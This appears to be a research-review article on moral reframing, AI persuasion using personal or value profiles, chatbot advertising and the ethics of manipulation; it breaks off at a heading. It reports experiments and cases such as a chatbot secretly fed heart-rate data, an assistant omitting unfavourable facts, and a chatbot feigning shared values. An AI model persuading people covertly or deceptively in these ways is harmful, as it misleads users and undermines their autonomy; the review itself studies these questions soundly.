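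The figures for "conservatives" in these comparisons describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. Because the sample leaned liberal, that person would be only slightly conservative, at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative).

The 2015 paper extended the idea to other issues and to liberal audiences. Conservatives read arguments for same-sex marriage and national health insurance, and liberals read arguments for high military spending and for making English the official language. According to Stanford News (2015), messages that fitted the audience's values were significantly more persuasive in all cases.

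Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, tried to turn voters against their own side's candidate in the 2016 US presidential election. In one experiment, 397 people read a message against Donald Trump. The loyalty version accused him of dodging the draft and putting himself before his country, and the fairness version accused him of discriminating against Muslims. In the other experiment, 392 people read a message against Hillary Clinton. The loyalty version said that she had failed American soldiers in Benghazi, and the fairness version criticised her for taking millions from Wall Street banks. Everyone then rated the candidate on three scales from 0 to 100. In this table, the matched message is the loyalty version for conservatives and the fairness version for liberals:

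| Rating | After mismatched message | After matched message |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives: warmth towards Trump | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| Conservatives: acceptance of Trump as president | 65.8 | 50.5 |
| Conservatives: likelihood of voting for Trump | 74.6 | 55.8 |
| Liberals: warmth towards Clinton | 54.6 | 42.0 |
| Liberals: acceptance of Clinton as president | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Liberals: likelihood of voting for Clinton | 76.0 | 63.3 |

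A 19-point drop in the stated likelihood of voting for Trump would be enormous in a real campaign, but this estimate comes from only 85 conservatives and has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 32 points.

The Clinton results are also weaker evidence for matching than they look. To show that matching matters, researchers need an interaction, where the difference between the two messages' effects depends on the reader's politics. Otherwise one message may just be the better argument for everybody. The interaction was significant on all three ratings of Trump but on none of the ratings of Clinton (the *p*-values were 0.09, 0.16 and 0.28, and the usual threshold is 0.05). Liberals did turn against Clinton more after the fairness message, but the experiment doesn't show that their politics were the reason.

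Neither experiment included a group that read no attack, so the gap could have arisen partly because the mismatched message annoyed people into supporting their candidate more strongly. Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledge this possibility, but they think the matched messages caused the gap because earlier studies with control groups suggested this.

### Replications and larger tests

Some later tests have been less encouraging. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated a well-known climate experiment, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016). They preregistered the work, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis looked best afterwards. The replication failed across two studies, as appeals to conservative values did not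 bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes or intentions. Such appeals might still have a small effect on some conservatives, but the main promise of the method was to bridge that divide.

Cavdar, Tepe and colleagues (2025) replicated the 2013 purity experiment with 699 Turkish speakers and found that the purity message improved conservatives' environmental attitudes, while the care message had no significant effect.

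The largest test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), compared the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little with the reader's party, contrary to theories of targeted messaging. This suggests that campaigns would gain little by choosing climate messages by party, though the study didn't directly test moral reframing.

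The evidence on mask-wearing is mixed. Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran a preregistered experiment on 597 American conservatives. Each watched one of five short videos. Four presented masks as a matter of loyalty to America, personal liberty, science or all three, and the fifth didn't discuss the benefits of masks. People who saw the loyalty video held weaker anti-mask beliefs than those who saw the fifth video, both immediately and a week later. The differences were small, and which video people watched explained only about 2% of the variation in their beliefs immediately afterwards.

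The liberty video argued that masks protect freedom by preventing lockdowns. It had no significant effect, although the researchers had good reason to expect one. In their earlier survey, the most common reason conservatives gave for not wearing a mask was that it was their own choice. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that people who doubted that masks worked found the video's argument hard to believe. An argument that appeals to the right value can therefore still fail if the audience doesn't accept the link between that value and the policy.

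People may also change their opinions without changing what they do. In preregistered tests, Kaplan and colleagues found no effect on mask-wearing in public, in crowded places or around family and friends. The loyalty video appeared to affect mask-wearing around family and friends only in an additional analysis that accounted for how much people liked the video. None of the messages in the climate megastudy increased donations. However, Feinberg and Willer (2015) cite a study by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013) in which appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effects lasted 14 weeks.

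*The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals*, a meta-analysis published in April 2026, describes the evidence that moral appeals change behaviour as mixed and says little is known about when they work. It defines moral appeals as messages meant to invoke moral obligations, a much wider category than messages matched to their audience's values. For example, a poster that tells everyone they have a duty to give blood is a moral appeal, but it isn't tailored to the reader. Even strong evidence that such posters work wouldn't show that knowing an audience's values makes a campaign more effective. Jansson and Strimling cite another meta-analysis, on matching, which found that messages can change attitudes and behaviour when they fit their audience, especially its goals, beliefs and values. However, it covered many kinds of matching besides moral reframing.

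### Which arguments change whose minds

Researchers call loyalty, authority and purity the "binding" moral foundations because they hold groups together, and care and fairness the "individualising" ones because they protect individuals. Studies of reframing have usually assumed that binding arguments work on conservatives and individualising arguments on liberals. Jansson and Strimling object that this misreads the surveys, which show that conservatives give weight to all five foundations. Earlier experiments were not designed to test whether individualising arguments also work on conservatives.

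They also criticise the use of single issues. Opinions on any one issue are noisy, and an apparent effect of moral language may come from some peculiarity of that issue or argument. They therefore used nine issues, including pornography, police violence and universal healthcare. They asked 375 Americans for their opinions on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. The second time, one group read a binding argument for each position, another read an individualising argument, and a control group read no arguments. These were the average changes in agreement:

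| Readers | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualising arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Both kinds of argument persuaded conservatives, but only individualising arguments persuaded liberals. The successful arguments moved people by 8 or 9 points compared with the control group. This is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, meaning that the gap between the group averages was about half the typical spread of individual scores. That is a respectable result for a few sentences of text, though Jansson and Strimling measured opinions only immediately after people had read the arguments.

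These results weaken the case for targeting by party. A campaign could send the care and fairness arguments to everyone and persuade conservatives about as well as it would with arguments tailored to them. Knowing people's party would mainly keep it from wasting binding arguments on liberals.

But the same experiment gives some support to targeting by individual values. At the end, participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jansson and Strimling scored from 0 to 5. Participants who had read binding arguments moved about 7 points further towards the position for each extra point they scored on the binding foundations. Those who had read individualising arguments moved about 11 points further for each extra point on care and fairness. Once the analysis included these scores, political leaning no longer made a significant difference. This favours felt fit over group membership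 as the explanation, but it is only a correlation, since people with different moral scores may also differ in other ways that affect how they respond.

### How moral arguments can harden attitudes

Moral arguments can also make people less willing to compromise. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans. Participants read about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some messages argued against the technology on moral grounds (harm, unfairness or lost freedom), others argued against it on practical grounds (cost and inefficiency), and a control text only described it.

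The moral and practical messages were about equally persuasive (*d* between 0.42 and 0.78). But people who read a moral message came to see their position more as a matter of right and wrong (*d* between 0.16 and 0.55), while the practical messages had a weaker, opposite effect.

The third experiment measured willingness to compromise. Readers of the moral message were more willing than the others to support a political candidate who refused to compromise. Participants also played a game for real money with someone who held the opposite view, in which the two reached a deal only if both picked the same policy. Those who had read the moral message conceded slightly less than the control group (*d* = 0.16). However, the moral message did not significantly reduce support for a candidate who was open to compromise.

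Anger and disgust may be part of the reason. Both were higher after the moral messages, and disgust was associated with stronger moral conviction in both experiments that measured it. In the 2013 environmental experiment, disgust also partly explained why the purity text worked on conservatives. The disgust that makes some reframed messages persuasive may therefore also make people more stubborn. Kodapanakkal and colleagues chose technologies that are less politicised than abortion or immigration, so the effect could be larger or smaller on those issues.

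Reframing can also put off a campaign's own supporters. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes an experiment in which liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights if it appealed to the sanctity of the family and social order. Jansson and Strimling cite a different result, in which progressive candidates who used binding language gained conservative support without losing liberals. If a reframed message does alienate supporters, a campaign has a reason to use microtargeting to send the conservative version only to conservatives.

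### Matching the person instead of the party

Feinberg and Willer (2019) stress that arguments must fit the recipient's personal concerns and values. Yet most experiments, including theirs, choose messages by the recipient's political side. One reason is that the researchers wanted to reduce political divisions, so they compared liberals with conservatives. Political side is also much easier to measure, because it takes one question and the standard moral questionnaire takes 30. Asking about morality just before a persuasive message may also affect how people respond to it. Partly for this reason, Jansson and Strimling gave their questionnaire last, so they couldn't use the answers to choose anyone's message.

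A person's politics is only a rough guide to their moral profile. In Jansson and Strimling's sample, conservatives scored 3.2 on the individualising foundations and 2.9 on the binding ones, so a campaign that assumed they cared most about loyalty or purity would often be wrong. The gap was wider for liberals, who scored 3.7 and 1.8.

A few experiments have matched messages to individuals, with conflicting results. In Kodapanakkal and colleagues' first experiment, 2,151 people reported how far their view of crime-surveillance technology rested on particular moral concerns. A week later they read one of several messages, including one about harm and one about liberty. The researchers had predicted that these two messages would each work best on people with the matching concern. They found no evidence of this, though all the messages worked. *Green and good* (2025), an experiment on climate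 messages, also found no benefit from matching, but people rated a message as less effective when it appealed to a value that mattered less to them.

*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people that gave more support for matching. The experiments compared messages matched to each person's actual top moral value with messages matched to an assumed one. Matching to the actual value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policy among both liberals and conservatives. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

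Most liberals and conservatives in these experiments had the same top value, care and compassion, which limits how much profiling can help. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 voters put care first. A campaign that sends everyone a care message matches those 600 without profiling. A system that guesses each voter's top value correctly 55% of the time matches only 550. To improve on this, the system has to be right more than 60% of the time, or depart from the care message only when it is very confident. Inferred profiles are often too inaccurate for this to be easy, and wrong guesses may do harm as well as waste the message.

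These experiments used values that people reported themselves, so they don't show how well matching works with inferred profiles. They also matched messages to one moral concern at a time. The flat-hunter stands out for her high security and low self-direction scores, neither of which measures a moral foundation. A message could appeal to her wish for safety and avoid mentioning independence, but these experiments can't show whether using both scores would persuade her better than using one.

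## Whether AI gains persuasive power from knowing a person's profile

AI systems can change people's opinions, but in the largest experiments they did so almost as well without a profile of the person as with one. People often conflate three questions: whether an AI can persuade, whether a profile makes it more persuasive, and whether an inferred profile is accurate enough to help. There is most evidence on the first question, less on the second, and least on the third.

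### Persuasion without a profile

The largest experiments appeared in 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Models given no information about the participant moved opinions by 8.5 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

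The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. But only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other prompts. A campaign can use this method on anyone, without needing personal data.

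It is less clear whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations), although results varied widely between studies. The AI had personal data in only one of the 12 comparisons, so the average is very weak evidence about whether knowing a person's profile makes AI more persuasive.

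### Climate appeals for each moral foundation

An early test of AI messages matched to moral values appeared in 2024. Researchers gave GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model now long out of date, very short prompts, such as a request for a political ad for climate action tailored to people who score high on fairness. The model wrote one appeal for each of the five moral foundations. Then 192 people divided 100 points among the appeals by how persuasive they found each one, and filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

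People who scored higher on fairness, authority or loyalty gave more points to the appeal written for that foundation, with standardised effects of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17. For fairness, this means that someone one standard deviation above average gave the fairness appeal about a quarter of a standard deviation more points than average. Care and purity scores did not significantly predict points for their matching appeals, although purity was the foundation that worked in Feinberg and Willer's first experiment with human-written texts. Political leaning predicted people's choices about as well as the moral scores did, and more liberal participants gave more points to the care and fairness appeals, with an effect of 0.22. A campaign that knew only people's politics might therefore have done nearly as well as one that knew their moral scores.

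The points show which appeal people preferred, not whether any appeal changed their minds. Everyone had to hand out all 100 points, even if they found all five appeals weak. A committed environmentalist might give 60 points to the fairness appeal because it expresses her existing opinion well. The researchers didn't measure opinions on climate policy before and after people read the appeals.

A later experiment in the same series came closer to real conditions. Each of 320 people read only one speech, appealing to either fairness or loyalty. They rated the speech as more persuasive when it suited their politics, but they weren't significantly more willing to donate to the politician giving it. Profiling also succeeded in one commercial test in the series. ChatGPT wrote each participant an ad for a weekend in Rome that fitted their most distinctive personality trait. People who saw this ad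 first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The same method made no significant difference for Nike trainers.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether disclosure changed the effect of iPhone ads matched to personality. Some of the 471 participants learned that an AI had written the ads, and others also learned that it had tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed how strongly people preferred the ads that matched their own personality. However, nobody was told that a company had profiled them personally, which might have provoked a stronger reaction. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which political ads matched to personality kept an advantage despite pop-up warnings.

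### Political ads and live debates

Much of the public worry about profiling voters goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used data from 50 million Facebook users to target political ads in the 2016 US presidential election. Its chief executive claimed it had swayed voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company folded in 2018. Its influence is hard to establish, but its claims were most likely exaggerated, according to Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*.

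Simchon and colleagues tested whether the basic idea works. They took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to score how much each would appeal to people high in openness, the personality trait linked to seeking new experiences. British participants rated the ads and answered a questionnaire on their own openness. The researchers then calculated the mismatch between each person and each ad:

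mismatch = | person's openness − ad's openness |

with both scores in standard deviations. In samples of 440 and about 800 people, ads with a larger mismatch got lower ratings for persuasiveness. The coefficients were −0.07 and −0.08.

They then asked AI models to rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The effect was weaker, at −0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and −0.01 for those by the older GPT-3, and the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. These experiments had no generic ad for comparison, so they can't show whether a tailored ad beats a good ad written for everyone. The effect may have arisen only because mismatched ads put people off.

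The most often cited result comes from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person was randomly assigned a side and argued for about ten minutes with either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers also told GPT-4 to use these facts astutely.

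Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers compared each type of debate with those between two humans who had no data about each other:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
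| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2% rise in odds doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would end up above a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the odds are 0.25. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.453, a chance of about 31%.

The 81.2% figure also doesn't measure the effect of personal data alone, because the comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4. Later papers have left this unclear. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, presents 81.2% as the gain from personalisation over "a persuader operating without personalization data", without mentioning that this persuader was human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Dividing the odds ratio for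 GPT-4 with the data (1.812) by the ratio without it (1.219) gives 1.486, a rise in odds of about 49%.

The original paper mistakenly described this difference as statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the rise as 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a *p*-value of 0.07. Personal data might have made GPT-4 much more persuasive or made no difference. The experiment had only 50 debates for each combination of opponent, access to personal data and type of topic, which is too few to tell. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human debaters.

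### Profiles against strong generic messages

Larger experiments have compared tailored AI messages with generic ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a 200-word message for each participant on the spot. Some messages used up to nine details about the person's demographics and politics, others used false details, and the rest were GPT-4's best message for a general audience.

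Averaged over four issues, the generic message moved opinions by 6.20 points, the correctly targeted one by 4.83 and the falsely targeted one by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly targeted messages wasn't statistically significant overall. But on sanctions against China, the targeted message moved opinions by 7.29 points, clearly less than the generic message's 11.94. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive.

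Teeny and Matz objected that this doesn't rule out AI improving personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and expected that stronger models or different methods might show an advantage.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered US experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to facts such as their age, religion, income, party and ideology. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and asked the other questions to help them persuade themselves.

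Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations were clearly better than the generic message. The question-based approach was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points, so tailoring may have helped, but probably not by much.

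Researchers need far more people to measure a benefit smaller than that. Hackenburg and colleagues had that many, and they tested three ways of using personal data. The first put the participant's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The other two combined this information with nine demographic and political facts. One used the combined data to train the model, and the other used it to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 that models achieved without it. No method added more than one point.

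This is good evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive, but only very slightly. Instructing the AI to provide facts added 2.29 points, more than five times as much as personal data did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use moral reframing, and these were significantly less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. This result counts against moral reframing as an all-purpose technique for AI. It doesn't show how well a model would do with an accurate value profile, because the models had to guess people's moral values from, at most, their opinions, reasons, demographics and politics.

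### Advertising and charity appeals

Advertising has produced a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone ads for people high in openness or neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. They tested these ads, and similar ones written by humans, on 400 people. People high in openness rated the phone in the AI's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other people, and were also more inclined to buy it. The neuroticism ad didn't appeal more to people high in neuroticism, who if anything seemed less inclined to buy the phone.

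The openness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two groups of people who saw the same ad. People who enjoy new experiences may like new phones however a company advertises them.

In a second experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues stopped tailoring ads to personality and compared AI ads with human ones that used the same general sales technique, such as an expert's endorsement or the product's popularity. People preferred the AI ad 59.1% of the time. The AI ads required no information about the viewers, though one of the researchers had picked the best of several AI outputs. The experiment measured which ad people liked and did not track purchases.

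*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals with real money. Participants read six short posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a person who differed from the reader on all four.

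AI posts raised slightly more than human ones in both experiments, which had 658 and 642 participants. Personalised posts raised more than generic ones only in the second, where they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine human and AI posts. The result shows that tailoring can affect what people do with money, but the decision cost them almost nothing.

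### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared personalised messages with generic ones used quite different data and measures:

| Experiment | Personal data | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Odds up 21.9% on human debaters | Odds up 81.2% on human debaters |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | 6.20 points | 4.83 points |
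| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, religion and politics | About 2.5 to 4 points | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics and politics | 8.5 points | About 8.9 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | 11.1% of the bonus | 13.7% of the bonus |

These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval is wide enough to be compatible with the tiny benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

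The benefit of tailoring is small partly because generic AI messages are already strong. Tailoring can only help much if different people respond to different arguments, and on many political issues they seem to respond to the same ones. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the main argument in each message from their experiments. The summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly changed how it presented its arguments rather than which arguments it made.

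The kind of data in a profile could also affect how persuasive the AI is. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged a group's beliefs or assumed that all its members thought alike. A message for a religious woman of 60 could then sound like a stereotype. A value profile describes the individual more directly, so it might work better than demographic facts. But most of these experiments didn't give the AI a value profile, and the one on climate appeals measured only which messages people preferred.

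Whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message doesn't explain the differences very well. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations more persuasive than single messages, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5, but personal data added little to those conversations, even though the AI could adjust as it went. Argyle and colleagues' conversations, in which GPT-4 was also given the participant's background, did no better than one generic message.

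Researchers also tend to find more evidence that matching works when they ask people to rate a message than when they measure a change of opinion or a willingness to pay. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, however, personalised posts raised more money than generic ones, even though people didn't rate the AI's personalised posts as more persuasive. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate the effect on behaviour.

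### What is lost when the profile is inferred

Almost all of these experiments used facts and scores that participants supplied themselves. A company that infers people's values from their conversations would have less accurate information, and one can estimate how much of the persuasive benefit it would lose.

Suppose that matching has a standardised effect of 0.2 when the profile comes from a questionnaire. This is close to the effects for fairness, authority and loyalty in the test of climate appeals, and to the average correlation of 0.17 that Simchon and colleagues quote from a review of message matching. Suppose also that a system's estimate correlates with the questionnaire score at 0.3. Among people whom the system places one standard deviation above average on security, the average questionnaire score is then only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation on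 the questionnaire is worth 0.2, so the effect that a campaign can actually use is

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Even detecting an effect of this size is hard. The last column below shows how many people an experiment would need for an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual significance level.

| Correlation between estimate and questionnaire | Usable effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the questionnaire itself) | 0.20 | about 190 |
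| 0.44 | 0.09 | about 1,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | about 2,200 |
| 0.18 | 0.04 | about 6,100 |

A chatbot achieved a value of 0.44 for personality when it steered the conversation towards revealing topics, while browsing data gave roughly 0.18 for fairness.

The calculation assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to how people respond to the message. If they are related, the campaign could do better or worse than the calculation predicts. For example, a system might infer loyalty from posts about the armed forces. Some of the people it selects won't especially value loyalty but may still respond well to a message about soldiers, so the campaign would do better than predicted. A system that infers a fear of crime from talk about burglary could also select criminologists, who may be unusually hard to frighten, so that campaign would do worse.

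A wrong profile can make a message less effective than a generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages based on false facts about the recipient were only about half as persuasive as generic ones. Caffier and colleagues' participants also rated wrongly personalised AI posts below generic ones. In the second experiment, the averages on a seven-point scale were 4.94 for generic AI posts, 4.93 for correctly personalised ones and 4.55 for wrongly personalised ones. However, wrongly personalised posts raised about as much in donations as generic ones (11.0% and 11.1% of the bonus). These posts were wrong about all four characteristics, whereas a real system would usually get some of them right.

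*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation people fear, in which a system uses information they don't know they are giving. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to work out their state of mind and adapt its tone. Before they knew about this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't.

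Across all the conversations where people had a clear starting opinion, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 when it had the data and 12 of 46 when it didn't. The difference is large, but the experiment was very small. The chatbot also received extra instructions only when it had the data, and these may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. A racing pulse is also temporary, while a value profile is supposed to describe someone for years.

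### Whether a small advantage matters

A small effect may matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. Simchon and colleagues estimated that showing 100,000 people ads that perfectly fit their personality, instead of ads with a typical mismatch, would persuade 2,490 more of them. They point out that a fraction of a percentage point often decides an election. But "persuaded" here means that a simulated person rated the ad above the middle of the scale, and far fewer people would change their vote because of the ad.

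Tailoring has also become much cheaper. A language model can write a thousand versions of an ad in minutes for very little money, while a human writer would need weeks. If a campaign already holds the profiles and has reached every undecided voter, even an extra 0.43 points may be worth having.

The same low cost also makes generic persuasion more attractive. By Hackenburg and colleagues' averages, personalising a million conversations would add 430,000 points of opinion change in total. A campaign could gain about as much by having another 51,000 conversations without profiles, at 8.5 points each. Inferred profiles would probably add less, so fewer extra conversations would match their benefit.

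Either method would probably be less persuasive outside an experiment. Participants are paid to read or talk, but most voters can close the window, and rival campaigns can use the same models to argue back.

The experiments may still understate what profiles can do. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and better ones might use a profile more intelligently. The experiments also tested only whether a profile improves the message, but a campaign can use profiles to choose whom to contact. For instance, it could send a frightening message about crime only to people who seem to value security. This could make the campaign more efficient even if the wording is the same for everyone.

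### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbot companies have conversations from which they could infer users' values, and a commercial reason to influence what those users buy. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that it chose them based on the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, and that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations. In October 2026, the news site 404 Media tested targeting by users' prompts and by contact lists that an advertiser uploads. Contact lists could let advertisers use value profiles created outside the chatbot. For example, an insurer that had scored its customers on how much they value security could in principle upload the names of the most anxious ones, and the chatbot company wouldn't need to know what they had in common.

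Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might start to see ads for boots. Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about religious or political views, philosophical beliefs, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership.

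Neither company is known to score users' moral values for advertising, and Meta's list excludes some of the subjects that reveal those values most directly. But excluding these subjects would not remove all the evidence of a user's values. Lee and colleagues' work on party affiliation showed how much a model can learn from texts on other subjects, and the flat-hunter's questions about door locks and fixed-rate mortgages don't fall under any of the excluded topics. A system that learns which ads she clicks on could also end up exploiting her concern for safety without naming or scoring it.

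Meguellati and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often overlooked personalised ads in a chatbot's answers unless the ads were labelled. When they were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less and found the ads more intrusive, which gives companies a reason to make labels easy to miss. The study concerned personalised ads in general, not ads matched to moral values.

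## When persuasion by moral profile becomes manipulation

Using a person's value profile to persuade her usually becomes manipulative when the persuader hides something she needs to judge the argument, or exploits a feeling the persuader knows doesn't fit the situation. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters, and whether either is necessary. The small effects found in persuasion experiments don't settle whether such persuasion is wrong, because trying to manipulate someone can wrong her even if she doesn't change her mind.

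### Four hard cases

Suppose a city proposes a subsidy for home batteries, which store solar power. The flat-hunter, who values security highly, could hear about it in four ways:

- A campaigner on her doorstep asks what matters to her. When she mentions safety, the campaigner explains that a battery would keep her lights on in a power cut, and adds that her own reason for supporting the subsidy is climate change.
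- A charity buys the woman's value profile and sends her a letter with the same argument. The letter doesn't mention the profile.
- An AI assistant answers her questions about the subsidy with true facts, but only those that fit her concern for safety. It leaves out the cost to taxpayers and the small risk of battery fires.
- A battery company's chatbot tells her that it, too, puts safety before everything else, because the company instructed it to.

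### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by thinking about the decision. Persuasion and coercion are open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

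Some of these weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. Others are personal, such as a particular fear. Susser and colleagues think digital profiles make the personal ones much easier to find. They see little wrong with a doctor advertising on a health website, but they call it manipulative when a psychiatrist's ads target people who seem depressed, at the times of day when those people probably feel worst.

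In their view the basic harm is to autonomy, the ability to decide for reasons one recognises as one's own. Hidden influence therefore harms a person even if it gets her to eat better, although a large enough benefit may justify it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy.

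A more basic objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as examples. A chatbot could tell a woman who prizes loyalty that her late father would be ashamed of how she plans to vote. She might see what it was doing and still feel too guilty to vote that way.

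Susser and colleagues suspect that cases of apparently open manipulation are usually failed attempts to hide an influence. They argue that people can take an influence into account once they notice it. But guilt often works on people who know who is causing it and why. For that reason, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it alone.

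### Influence that gets around reason

Another common definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses reason, is too narrow. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as people imagine, but not guilt trips, which give their targets something to think about. Extending the definition to every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview.

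If moral reframing is manipulative because it triggers gut feelings, then so are most other moral appeals, including asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's place.

Newer versions of the idea focus on interference with reason. Massimo Renzo, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that a manipulator uses a person's ability to reason while intentionally undermining her efforts to respond to her reasons. She may then make a bad choice, or a good choice for the wrong reason. This describes profile-based persuasion better, because a matched message usually contains an argument. But it is hard to specify which reasons count. A safety argument may address the reasons the flat-hunter thinks she has while distracting her from better ones, such as what she can afford.

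### Feelings and beliefs the persuader considers faulty

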